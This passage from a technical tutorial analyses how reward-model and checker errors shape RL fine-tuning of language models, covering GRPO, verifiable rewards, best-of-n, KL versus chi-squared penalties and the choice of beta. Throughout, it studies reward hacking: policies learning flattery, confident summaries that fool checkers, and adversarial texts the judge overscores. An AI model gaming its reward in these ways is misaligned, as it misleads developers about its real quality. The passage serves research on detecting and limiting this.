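A 10% difference in variance is much harder to detect than a bias of 0.3. Even if the developer could observe the errors directly, an 80% chance of detecting the difference in variance would take about 3,500 responses of each kind, compared with 175 matched pairs for the bias. Noise in the labels and in the judge's scores further increases the number of responses needed. These figures also depend on the errors following a bell curve. When β is small, the largest errors mostly determine the average of exp(e/β), so a few very large ones can matter more than the variance.

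Fresh noise can differ between the two groups by any amount without moving the optimum. When measuring, though, the developer has to separate fresh noise from error that persists when the same response is scored again. Single scores mix the two and can show a difference in variance that repeated scoring would remove.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

Many developers train models on problems with definite answers and reward each response with 1 if a checker accepts it and 0 if not. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Random error here means wrong verdicts. Let TPR (the true-positive rate) be the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and FPR (the false-positive rate) the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct, the average reward is TPR for a correct answer and FPR for a wrong one. The difference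 is Youden's index,

J = TPR − FPR.

If a share c of a group's answers is correct, the group's average reward is FPR + J·c. After GRPO subtracts this average, a correct answer has an average advantage of J(1 − c) and a wrong one has −J·c. A perfect checker, with J = 1, would give 1 − c and −c. The errors therefore multiply both advantages by J, and the false-positive rate matters only through its effect on J. Gupta and Joshi note that this scaling is exact when the algorithm only subtracts the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor.

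When J is zero, correct and wrong answers receive the same average reward, so the policy has nothing to learn from. When J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average, so each update tends to make them more probable and further training makes the policy worse. Rad and colleagues prove that without a KL penalty or clipping, GRPO drives the share of wrong answers towards zero for any positive J and towards 100% for any negative J. As they predicted, training runs with randomly flipped verdicts changed direction at J = 0.

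A checker can have a negative J and still give the right verdict most of the time. Suppose 10% of answers are correct, and the checker accepts 10% of the correct ones and 15% of the wrong ones. It is right 77.5% of the time, mostly because it rejects wrong answers, but its J is −0.05, so training on it would reverse learning.

J varies widely among real checkers. Gupta and Joshi report that on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was 0.90. A language model checking the same kind of answer rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50. J can also fall during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Even if it accepted every correct answer, its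 J would have dropped from 0.68 to 0.17.

With a KL penalty on raw rewards, wrong verdicts also change where training ends, and it matters whether they are fresh or persistent. If the checker redraws its errors each time, the log-odds of a correct answer rise by J/β. If it repeats them, each group's average weight includes responses that always get the wrong verdict, and the odds are multiplied by

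(1 − TPR + TPR·exp(1/β)) / (1 − FPR + FPR·exp(1/β)).

This ratio is above 1 exactly when J is positive, so learning moves in the same direction in both cases. The table assumes that 20% of answers start out correct and β = 0.25.

| TPR | FPR | J | Correct after training, fresh errors | Correct after training, persistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 93% | 93% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 80% | 51% |
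| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 45% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 10% | 13% |

As β approaches zero, fresh errors stop mattering for any positive J, and the share of correct answers approaches 100%. Persistent errors impose a ceiling, because the odds can't grow by more than a factor of TPR/FPR. For the checker in the second row, that factor is 4.5, so the share can't pass 53%. The ceiling depends mainly on false acceptances, but J weights both kinds of error equally. In tests that Gupta and Joshi cite, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM wrongly rejected 39.2% of correct answers and wrongly accepted only 2.0% of incorrect ones. Its J of 0.59 is close to the language model's 0.50, although the tests used different data. But if all the errors were persistent, the reward model could raise a starting share of 20% to 88%, while the language model could raise it only to 38%.

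GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025) proves that, combined with a KL penalty, this makes even fresh random errors lower the final share of correct answers. By its formula, a policy that starts at 20% with β = 0.5 ends near 100% with a perfect checker and at 92% with the checker in the second row. A standard correction from supervised learning is to subtract FPR from each reward and divide by J, which restores the correct average. The paper notes that this has no effect in GRPO, because standardizing the scores cancels both steps.

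False rejections also slow the last stage of learning. Rad and colleagues show that when the checker accepts every correct answer, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. With any false rejections, it falls only as 1/t, so cutting wrong answers from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the total training time by about ten instead of about three. The reason is again that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Once nearly all answers are correct, a checker without false rejections gives nearly identical rewards, and the division magnifies the few remaining differences. False rejections keep the rewards varied, which prevents this magnification.

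All of this assumes that the checker treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones overall, but 95% of wrong answers that end with a confident summary. J is 0.7 overall, but −0.05 when correct answers are compared only with those wrong ones. A policy that can produce the summary at will can therefore earn more reward by doing so. The overall J doesn't reveal this directional bias.

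### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling scores each response once and picks the highest score, so fresh zero-mean noise doesn't cancel as it does over many training updates. The chosen response wins partly because of a lucky error. In a single round of best-of-n, fresh noise is therefore as harmful as persistent error of the same size.

In the running example, the best of eight responses chosen by a perfect judge is on average 1.42 points better than a typical one. With random error of 1 point, the gain falls to 1.42/√2 = 1.01. Rescoring reduces only the fresh part of the error. If the error variance is 0.36 fresh and 0.64 persistent, averaging four scores for each response raises the gain to 1.08, and further rescoring can't raise it above 1.11. With one right-or-wrong verdict per answer, the checker with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2 can't select correct answers more than 53% of the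 time from a policy that starts at 20% correct, however many answers are sampled. If all the checker's errors are fresh, taking the majority of five verdicts on each answer raises this limit to 81%.

The bias of 0.3 raises flattery in the best of eight only from 10% to 13%, while the random error removes almost a third of the possible gain in quality. Random error is therefore the larger problem for a developer who uses the judge only to pick among a few responses. Unequal noise also increases flattery, even when it is fresh. If the judge had no bias, but its fresh noise had a standard deviation of 1.5 points for flattering responses and 1 point for plain ones, the best of eight would also be flattering 13% of the time.

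Some developers fine-tune the policy on the winners of best-of-n. Using more prompts makes the result depend less on chance, but it doesn't recover the quality lost to noise, because the winners are still only 1.01 points better on average.

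## Checking for rare, extreme overscoring

A judge's average bias and the spread of its errors describe how it scores ordinary responses, but give little information about responses that the reference policy almost never gives, which the judge may overscore enormously. Such responses can still make up most of a trained policy's output, which is called the extremal Goodhart effect. This can happen because the weight exp(score/β) grows so fast that one response with a huge score can outweigh a million ordinary ones.

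### One response in a million

Suppose one in a million of the reference policy's responses contains a phrase that makes the judge score it 5 points too high. These responses raise the average score by only 0.000005 points, while flattery in the running example raises it by 0.03. But training multiplies the odds of such a response by exp(5/β).

The table shows how common the confusing responses become if the judge makes no other errors. In the second column, they vary in quality just as other responses do. In the third, they are all of average quality, so they must compete with the best ordinary responses, which are at most 3 points above average.

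| β | Share, if quality varies as usual | Share, if all are of average quality | The policy's average quality when they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | 0.009% | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 0.35% | 1.7 |
| 0.35 | 62% | 4.6% | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 99.8% | 51% | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | over 99.99% | 92% | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 0.0 |

A policy that gave only confusing responses would move ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats from the reference policy. The penalty for that is 13.8β points, which is smaller than the 5-point gain when β is below 0.36. As β falls, quality (last column) rises at first, because the policy also shifts toward better ordinary responses. Quality then falls back to that of the reference policy, while the judge's average score keeps rising.

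A real training run might never produce such a response. The chance of at least one among the 61,440 responses in the *MatrixReward* run is about 6%. GRPO also limits the effect of a single outlier. In a group of eight, no standardized score can exceed √7, or about 2.65, whether the judge overscored the response by 5 points or by 5,000. The danger is greater if milder versions of the phrase are more common and also earn extra points, because the policy can then move toward the extreme version in small steps.

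### Light and heavy tails

How often very large errors occur depends on the tail of the error distribution. A tail is *heavy* if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that for every t > 0, exp(t·x) · P(error > x) grows without limit as x increases. A bell curve has a *light* tail, so with a standard deviation of 1 point, errors above 10 points almost never occur. With a heavy tail where P(error > x) = 1/x³, one score in a thousand has an error that large.

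If the judge's errors have a heavy tail, the average of exp(error/β) is infinite for every β. The normalizing sum Z is then infinite too, so no tilted optimum exists.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that in this case some policy reaches any average score, however high, at a KL divergence as close to zero as desired. Their construction picks a high threshold t and moves probability until responses scoring above t have a total probability of c/t. The average score rises by at least about c points, since each of those responses scores more than t. The divergence is roughly

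(c/t) · ln[(c/t) / P(score > t)].

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

With the same 1/x³ tail as before, giving 1% of the probability to responses that score above 1,000 raises the average score by 15 points and requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Giving 0.001% to responses that score above 1,000,000 produces the same gain with only 0.0003 nats. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, this gain would require at least 15²/2 = 112.5 nats.

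True quality gains almost nothing from this, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity can barely move when the divergence is tiny. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, its average can rise by at most √(2 × KL), which is 0.024 points at 0.0003 nats. The policy nearly always responds as the reference policy would, so a developer who read a few hundred responses would probably notice nothing.

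The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it's more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing. Training would also have to sample the extreme responses before it could reinforce them. A score of 1,000 among ordinary scores is easy to spot in a log.

Light-tailed error that is independent of quality has a much better outcome. In the earlier bell-curve calculation, such error left the gain in quality at a given β unchanged, and the same is true of other light tails. As β falls, average quality keeps rising towards the best available, or without limit if quality has no maximum. (This requires a finite Z. An exponential tail counts as light, but its Z becomes infinite once β is small enough.)

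Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, find that when quality has upper and lower limits, the result of best-of-n sampling depends on the tail of the judge's error. As n grows, the quality of the chosen response approaches the maximum if the error follows a bell curve, but eventually returns to the average if the error has a power-law tail. With Laplace error, whose tail is exponential, quality levels off between the average and the maximum. If the running example's judge had Laplace error with a standard deviation of 1 point and quality stayed within 3 points of its average, the gain would level off at about 1.3 points.

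### When errors depend on quality

Independence is a strong assumption. In general, training multiplies the original probability of each quality level by exp(quality/β) and by the average of exp(error/β) at that level. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) derives an extra factor of this kind and gives an example in which that factor causes training to lower the true acceptance rate.

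An unbiased judge with light-tailed errors can still give almost all its extremely high scores to mediocre responses. Kwa and colleagues describe a judge whose error averages zero at every level of quality, but has a variance of 4 for responses within a point of average quality and is always zero for the rest. As the score threshold rises, the average quality of the responses that pass it approaches 1 point above the overall average, because the better mediocre responses need a smaller error to pass. Kwa and colleagues state that it approaches the overall average instead. In either case, it doesn't rise without limit, whereas it would if the error were independent of quality.

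Gui and colleagues prove a more general version for best-of-n. If the judge's error follows a bell curve whose spread depends on quality, then as the number of samples grows without limit, best-of-n selects responses from whichever quality level has the largest spread. If the error varies most on bad responses, best-of-n eventually does worse than picking at random. They simulated six judges of that kind with up to 512 samples. For four of them, quality rose and then fell as the number of samples increased, though one of those four ranked up to 83% of pairs correctly.

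Real reward models show signs of this pattern. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a model, using six reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. Suppose that correct answers average 1 point higher and that the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for incorrect ones. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the KL-regularized optimum favours incorrect answers once β falls below (1.3² − 1²)/(2 × 1) = 0.345. For best-of-n, Yano and colleagues estimate that the top incorrect score catches up with the top correct one at about

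n = exp[(gap in averages)² / (2 × (gap in standard deviations)²)],

which is 260 samples here.

### Real scores have limits

Kwa and colleagues count a distribution as heavy-tailed for practical purposes if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it over that range. They need this practical definition because a language model with a finite context window can read only finitely many texts, so its scores have a maximum and, strictly speaking, no heavy tail.

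Many AI judges have much tighter limits, such as a scale from 0 to 1. Catastrophic Goodhart can't happen on such a scale, because the average score can rise by at most √(KL/2), or 0.012 points at 0.0003 nats. But a rare response can still dominate the policy's output at an ordinary divergence. If a typical response scores 0.6 and a worthless one scores 1.0, then at β = 0.02 the worthless one's weight is exp(0.4/0.02), or about 485 million, times the typical one's. That is the same ratio as for the 5-point error at β = 0.25. A bounded scale offers little protection against this unless β is large compared with the scale's range.

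### Tails measured in reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B, on 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 shorter sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat. The researchers compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions, and used the Hill estimator to measure how slowly the tail of the score distribution shrinks.

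The Pythia scores on random text and the Starling scores on generated text were close to a bell curve. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The generated text is the better test, since no developer starts from a policy that writes random tokens.

They then searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, and Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise its average score by about 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so higher scores may exist.

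Light-tailed, independent errors can't explain the fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues observed, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on quality.

Later work supports the finding about light tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. The researchers had to create heavy tails artificially for some of their experiments.

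But the top-scored responses may not be good even when the scores have a light tail. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. For each of the 65 combinations of model and task, they compared how often the four top-scored responses were correct with how often all 32 were. The top four were correct less often in six combinations, all in code generation. The program that Starling-7B scored highest out of 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a randomly picked one. For the much larger Nemotron-340B, the difference was 7.6 points.

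Estimates of tail shape are also easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, scored models' text with a toxicity classifier. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index, a measure of how heavy the tail is, by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 1 also made the estimates misleading. The indices were about 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean very heavy tails, but on a log-odds scale they were close to zero or negative, which means light tails. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in the index requires at least 31,400 prompts per model.

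### When the average bias misleads

The b/β rule assumes that the judge overscores every response with a trait by the same amount. If the overscore d varies from response to response and is independent of quality, the trait's log-odds change by

ln E[exp(d/β)],

where the average is over responses with the trait. This is never less than b/β, because the exponential gives large overscores more weight than small ones.

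Suppose the judge adds 5 points to 6% of flattering responses and nothing to the rest. The average bias is still 0.3, but flattery rises from 10% to 52% at β = 1, compared with 13% under the b/β rule. At β = 0.25, it rises to almost 100%, compared with 27% under the rule.

Extreme scores for responses *without* the trait can reverse the shift. In a counterexample by Shapira and colleagues, every response with the trait scores 1, while responses without it usually score 0 but occasionally get a high score R. Suppose R is 3 points and occurs in one in a thousand responses without the trait, and the trait starts at 10%. Responses with the trait then score 0.997 points higher on average.

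| β | Frequency predicted from the average advantage | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 37% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 12% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 3.6% |

The average advantage predicts the shift well at β = 1, but predicts the wrong direction at β = 0.25. The trait becomes rarer there because the policy concentrates on the few plain responses that score 3. Shapira and colleagues also plotted reward scores for three randomly chosen prompts and found different degrees of skew, so differences in the tails also occur outside invented examples.

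### How to check the tail

The most direct check is to read the responses that the judge scores highest. The developer can sample 10,000 responses from the reference policy, rank them by score within each prompt, and get trusted quality labels for the top 1%. For the running example's judge, if quality and error follow bell curves, half of any high score is true quality, so the top 1% should be about 1.9 points better than average. A much smaller gain suggests that the judge fails at the top of its range. The developer can then have the judge rescore these responses and use only the new scores, to separate random error from overscoring that the policy can learn.

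The developer should also calculate how common each trait is at successive score levels. In the running example, flattery appears in 10% of all responses, 14% of the top 10%, 16% of the top 1% and 18% of the top 0.1%. A constant bias of 0.3 points produces this gradual increase. If flattery instead appeared in half of the top 0.1%, the average bias would badly understate how common it becomes at small β. The developer can use the same samples to calculate the weighted prediction of the trait's frequency described earlier, unless one or two responses carry most of the weight.

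This check requires labels. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to predict where limiting the number of samples would help on the other half. The correctness of the top-scored responses predicted this with an AUC of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's ordinary accuracy at ranking responses did nearly as well, at 0.97. The spread of the top scores, which needs no labels, did worse than chance.

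Sampling can't detect the rarest problems. If a kind of response doesn't appear among 10,000 samples, the developer can be 95% sure only that its frequency is below about 3 in 10,000. At β = 0.25, a 5-point overscore is dangerous down to a frequency of about 2 in a billion. When β is small, a developer can search for texts that fool the judge, as Kwa and colleagues did, and watch for unusually high scores during training. The developer can also cap scores. If no response can score more than M points above another, training can't change the ratio of any two responses' probabilities by more than a factor of exp(M/β). However, the judge then no longer distinguishes between responses above the cap.

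### Penalties that limit rare responses

A KL penalty restrains rare responses weakly because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities. The strictest alternative is to cap the ratio itself. If no response may become more than 1,000 times as probable as it was, a kind of response that starts at one in a million can't exceed 0.1%, however highly the judge scores it. Best-of-n has such a cap built in. Clipping in PPO and GRPO doesn't cap the total change, because it compares the policy with a recent version of itself instead of the reference policy. Increases of 20% per update compound to a factor of a million after 76 updates.

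The chi-squared divergence is a smoother alternative. It averages the ratio, minus 1, over the new policy's responses:

χ² = Σ π(y) · [π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1].

| Change in the policy | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery rises from 10% to 27% | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| A one-in-a-million response rises to 1% | 0.08 | 100 |

The two changes are about equally large in KL divergence, but the second is about 300 times larger in chi-squared. In the 1/x³ example, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000 cuts the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats but raises chi-squared from 100,000 to 100 million.

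With a chi-squared penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor that rises linearly with its score, with a floor of zero, rather than exponentially as with a KL penalty. Suppose quality doesn't vary and the chi-squared penalty is loose enough for the bias of 0.3 to raise flattery to 27%, as it does under a KL penalty at β = 0.25. A one-in-a-million response overscored by 5 then rises to only about 32 in a million, whereas under the KL penalty it would take over 99% of the probability. A chi-squared penalty therefore limits the effect of rare, extreme overscoring, but an ordinary bias can still shift the policy.

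Chi-squared also limits how much of a rise in score can come from error. For any quantity with a standard deviation of σ under the reference policy, the average can't change by more than σ√χ². If the running example's policy has a chi-squared divergence of 1, the judge's error can account for a rise of about 1 point at most, so any further rise in score must be real quality. This holds even for heavy tails if the variance is finite. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound of this kind that depends on r, the correlation between the judge's score and true quality under the reference policy. With both gains measured in standard deviations,

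true gain ≥ (1/r) · [gain in score − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

In the language model tests of these penalties, a small reward model supplied the training reward and a larger one measured true quality. The untrained policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median over five runs was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. That difference of 0.13 is far smaller than the gain of more than 7 points from using either penalty. It is also smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs, which was 0.27. The chi-squared runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

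Zhang and colleagues analyse Rényi divergences, a family that includes a logarithmic version of chi-squared. They prove that limiting such a divergence also limits the gain in score for a broad class of heavy tails where limiting KL does not. In their experiments with stretched rewards and with attacks on a reward model, the stronger members of the family kept the judge's score closer to true quality than KL did. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reports that KL is still the most popular choice as of 2026 and that many alternatives have appeared in one generation of models and disappeared in the next.

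## Choosing the penalty coefficient or the number of samples

Raising β reduces the rise in flattery, but it also reduces the gain in quality. In the bell-curve model, true quality rises by 1/β points and the log-odds of flattery rise by b/β. Dividing one by the other removes β:

rise in log-odds of flattery / gain in quality = b.

With the running example's bias of 0.3, each point of quality adds 0.3 to the log-odds of flattery, whether β is 1 or 0.1. A developer can use β to choose how much of both to accept, but only a better judge improves the ratio of quality to flattery. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about imperfect rewards in general, calling the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage without repairing the reward.

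The log-odds of flattery rise by a constant amount for each point of quality, but the percentage does not. The first point of quality raises flattery by 3 percentage points, from 10% to 13%, and the third raises it by 4.6. Real quality also has an upper limit. As the policy approaches it, quality levels off while the log-odds of flattery keep rising, so a small β adds more flattery per point of quality than a large one.

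### Setting β from a ceiling on the trait

The developer can start from the highest frequency of flattery they are willing to accept, p_max, and solve the b/β rule for β:

β = b / (ln[p_max/(1 − p_max)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)]),

where p₀ is the starting frequency. For a ceiling of 20% in the running example, the log-odds may rise from −2.20 to −1.39, or by 0.81. So β must be at least 0.3/0.81 = 0.37.

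| Ceiling on flattery | Smallest β | Quality gain, bell curve | Quality gain, capped at 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.65 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 0.37 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 30% | 0.22 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 7.3 | 2.8 |

The last two columns show how much quality a developer loses by applying the flattery ceiling. In the bell-curve model, a developer who would otherwise have used β = 0.25 loses 1.3 points of quality by keeping flattery at 20% instead of 27%. If no response can be more than 3 points above average, the loss is only 0.4 points, and allowing 50% flattery instead of 20% gains just 0.7 points.

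If b is measured at 0.3 from 1,000 matched pairs, with a standard error of 0.045, the true bias could plausibly be as large as 0.37, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. Using 0.37 raises β to 0.46 and lowers the quality gain in the bell-curve model to 2.2 points. If flattery also lowers quality by c points, b − c replaces b in the formula.

Using the overall starting frequency is cautious if the bias is the same on every prompt. If the bias varies between prompts, the developer has to adjust β until the average frequency over groups of prompts meets the ceiling. With several traits, the developer uses the largest β that any of them needs. Suppose the same judge also overscores invented citations by 0.5 points, and the developer wants to keep their frequency, which starts at 1%, below 5%. That needs a β of only 0.30, which is less than flattery needs, so the ceiling on flattery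 still determines β.

For right-or-wrong rewards, Dymetman similarly replaces β with a target share of correct answers. The formula is the same with b = 1, because an accepted answer scores one point more than a rejected one. With a perfect checker, raising the share of correct answers from 20% to 90% requires β = 0.28.

### Score scales and group normalization

The β in the table assumes that quality has a standard deviation of 1 point. Multiplying every score by c has the same effect as dividing β by c (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*). If the running example's judge used a scale on which quality had a standard deviation of 0.15, its bias would be 0.045 and meeting the 20% ceiling would require a β of 0.055.

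GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation complicates this, because it scales each prompt's scores differently. In the running example, scores have a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the bias of 0.3 becomes 0.21 after the division. On a prompt where scores have a standard deviation of only 0.1 apart from the bias, the same bias becomes 2.2. In the extreme case, if seven plain responses in a group of eight get identical scores and the eighth flatters, the eighth gets the maximum standardized score of 2.65, even if the bias is only 0.001 points.

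Dividing scores by the reference policy's standard deviation on each prompt can raise the ratio of bias to quality. Suppose that quality has a standard deviation of 1 on half the prompts and 0.1 on the other half, and that the judge has no random error. With raw scores, the log-odds of flattery rise by an average of 0.6 for each point of average quality gained. With the division, they rise by 2.4, because it strengthens the bias most on the prompts where there is least quality to gain.

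Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards has a small effect when the rewards are right-or-wrong. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on training language models to recommend items, calculates that in groups of eight the divisor stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant. But when the reward is the share of 40 people who named an item, an item named by one person can earn the same advantage as an item named by all 40. In one run with such rewards, the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A run on another model, with a control on length, trained normally, and the paper describes the amplification as a worst case.

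The division can also lower the quality of the trained model by magnifying random error. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a reward model's scores with and without the division. Removing it raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the score on a set of creative writing tasks from 61.1% to 68.1%. Removing it made little difference on mathematics with exact right-or-wrong rewards. GPT-4o judged the AlpacaEval and creative writing responses, so some of the improvement could reflect biases it shares with the reward model.

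Division can also change where training ends. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards that include a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. For a policy choosing between two answers in groups of four, the calculated endpoint was 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A trained 9-billion-parameter model ended at 0.695.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes three popular algorithms as differing mainly in what they do with the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) includes another option in its comparisons, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This rescales every prompt's scores by the same factor, so the developer can correct for it by adjusting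 β. In the running example, dividing every score by 1.4 lowers the nominal β needed for the 20% ceiling from 0.37 to 0.26.

### Other reasons the nominal β can mislead

The penalty that the software applies may also differ from β times the KL divergence. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) analyses the common practice of clipping each response's log-ratio of new to old probability. If the limit is 5, the penalty stops growing once a response has become 148 times as probable. For the one-in-a-million response that the judge overscores by 5 points, the full penalty of 13.8β is too weak to offset the error only when β is below 0.36, but the clipped penalty of 5β is too weak whenever β is below 1. Clipping makes the estimated penalty less noisy, but Tang and colleagues show that more data doesn't remove the mismatch that clipping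 creates.

Where the software applies the penalty also matters. When Shah and colleagues subtracted GRPO's KL estimate from the reward instead of adding it to the loss, training collapsed partly or completely at every coefficient β they tried.

Some methods replace the reference policy with a more recent one during training. Each new stage then multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(score/β), so five completed stages at β = 1 have the same effect as one at β = 0.2. In the running example, flattery would reach 33% instead of 13%, with β still at 1. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses penalties that measure distance from a moving reference.

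### KL targets, early stopping and no penalty

Some developers choose a target divergence and let the software set β. *BoostAPR* (2026), which trains a model to repair programs, adjusts β to keep the KL divergence near 0.1. Such software raises β when the divergence is above the target and lowers β when the divergence is below the target. The scale of the scores then doesn't matter, because β adjusts to it.

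A KL target still implies a β. In the bell-curve model, a target of D nats corresponds to

β = √((1 + σ²) / (2D)),

where σ² is the variance of the judge's persistent error. (This leaves out the small divergence due to flattery.) The 20% ceiling in the running example allows about 3.7 nats if all the random error is fresh and 7.4 if it is all persistent. The rise in flattery accounts for only 0.04 nats of either total, so a developer can't detect it by watching the KL divergence.

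The developer also needs to know whether the software measures KL per response or per token. In the running example, a limit of 0.1 nats per response allows quality to rise by at most 0.45 points and flattery to rise only to about 11%. A limit of 0.1 nats per token allows 50 nats over a response of 500 tokens.

Stopping a run early also sets an effective β. In an idealized algorithm without a penalty, each update multiplies every response's probability by exp(η × score), where η is the step size, and rescales the total to 1. After T updates, the weight is exp(ηT × score), which gives the tilted optimum for

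β = 1/(ηT).

Halving the number of updates doubles the effective β, so it reduces quality and flattery together, as a larger penalty would. This equivalence is only approximate for ordinary gradient updates, because they move rare traits more slowly.

Measuring how often the trait appears at each checkpoint is more reliable. With 1,000 responses on separate prompts, a measured flattery rate of 18% has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. Stopping at that checkpoint would keep the true rate below 20% with about 95% confidence, if the method of counting flattery is accurate.

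A recipe with no KL penalty relies entirely on limits such as the length of the run and the size of its steps. Longer runs and larger steps lower the effective β. Once the policy has gained most of the available quality, further training mainly increases flattery.

### What recent training reports describe

Many developers now leave the penalty out. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, calls this common practice and says it caused neither over-optimization nor unstable training. *Olmo 3* also omits the division by the standard deviation, because it gives extra weight to questions that are too hard or too easy. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) omits both in five runs on a 120-billion-parameter model. Those runs train a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, which may itself limit how far the policy moves. *Aryabhata 2* (2026)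 dropped the penalty because the policy and the reference model didn't both fit in the memory of two GPUs.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the penalty by subject and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. Its version of GRPO subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. It also corrects the KL estimate for responses generated by an older copy of the policy. None of the versions that Shah and colleagues studied had a correct gradient in that case. *DeepSeek-V4* uses similar settings to train specialist models, then trains a single model to imitate more than ten of them. This last stage uses no judge scores, but the final model can still inherit habits that a specialist learned from its judge.

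The penalty seems most useful when the reward is weak. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model became unstable after 350 steps. Adding a KL penalty and other changes, such as reshaping the rewards, extended stable training to 950 steps. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without these measures. These experiments don't isolate the penalty's effect, but *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) does so for models rewarded for their own certainty, which can make their responses shorter and less varied. A coefficient of 0.005 slowed this collapse compared with no penalty.

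Lamparth and colleagues use a small fixed penalty coefficient of 0.02, as does *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. With GRPO's division, the effective coefficient in the running example would be about 0.028, and the policy at the tilted optimum would flatter more than 99.9% of the time. A run with such a small coefficient probably ends long before the penalty balances the bias, so its length and step size limit flattery more than β does.

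Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a stronger penalty helps. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the scores of a 14-billion-parameter judge, with penalty coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and used the larger gpt-oss-120b to measure true quality. All five policies showed similar reward hacking: the training judge's scores rose while true quality fell. This fits the claim that β can't repair a judge, but the coefficients may have been too low to show the effect of a strong penalty. By the same calculation as before, flattery in the running example still reaches 48% even at 0.1.

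### Choosing the number of samples

With best-of-n sampling, the developer chooses n instead of β. The table is based on the earlier KL formula and the assumption that quality and random error each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The flattery rates are approximate.

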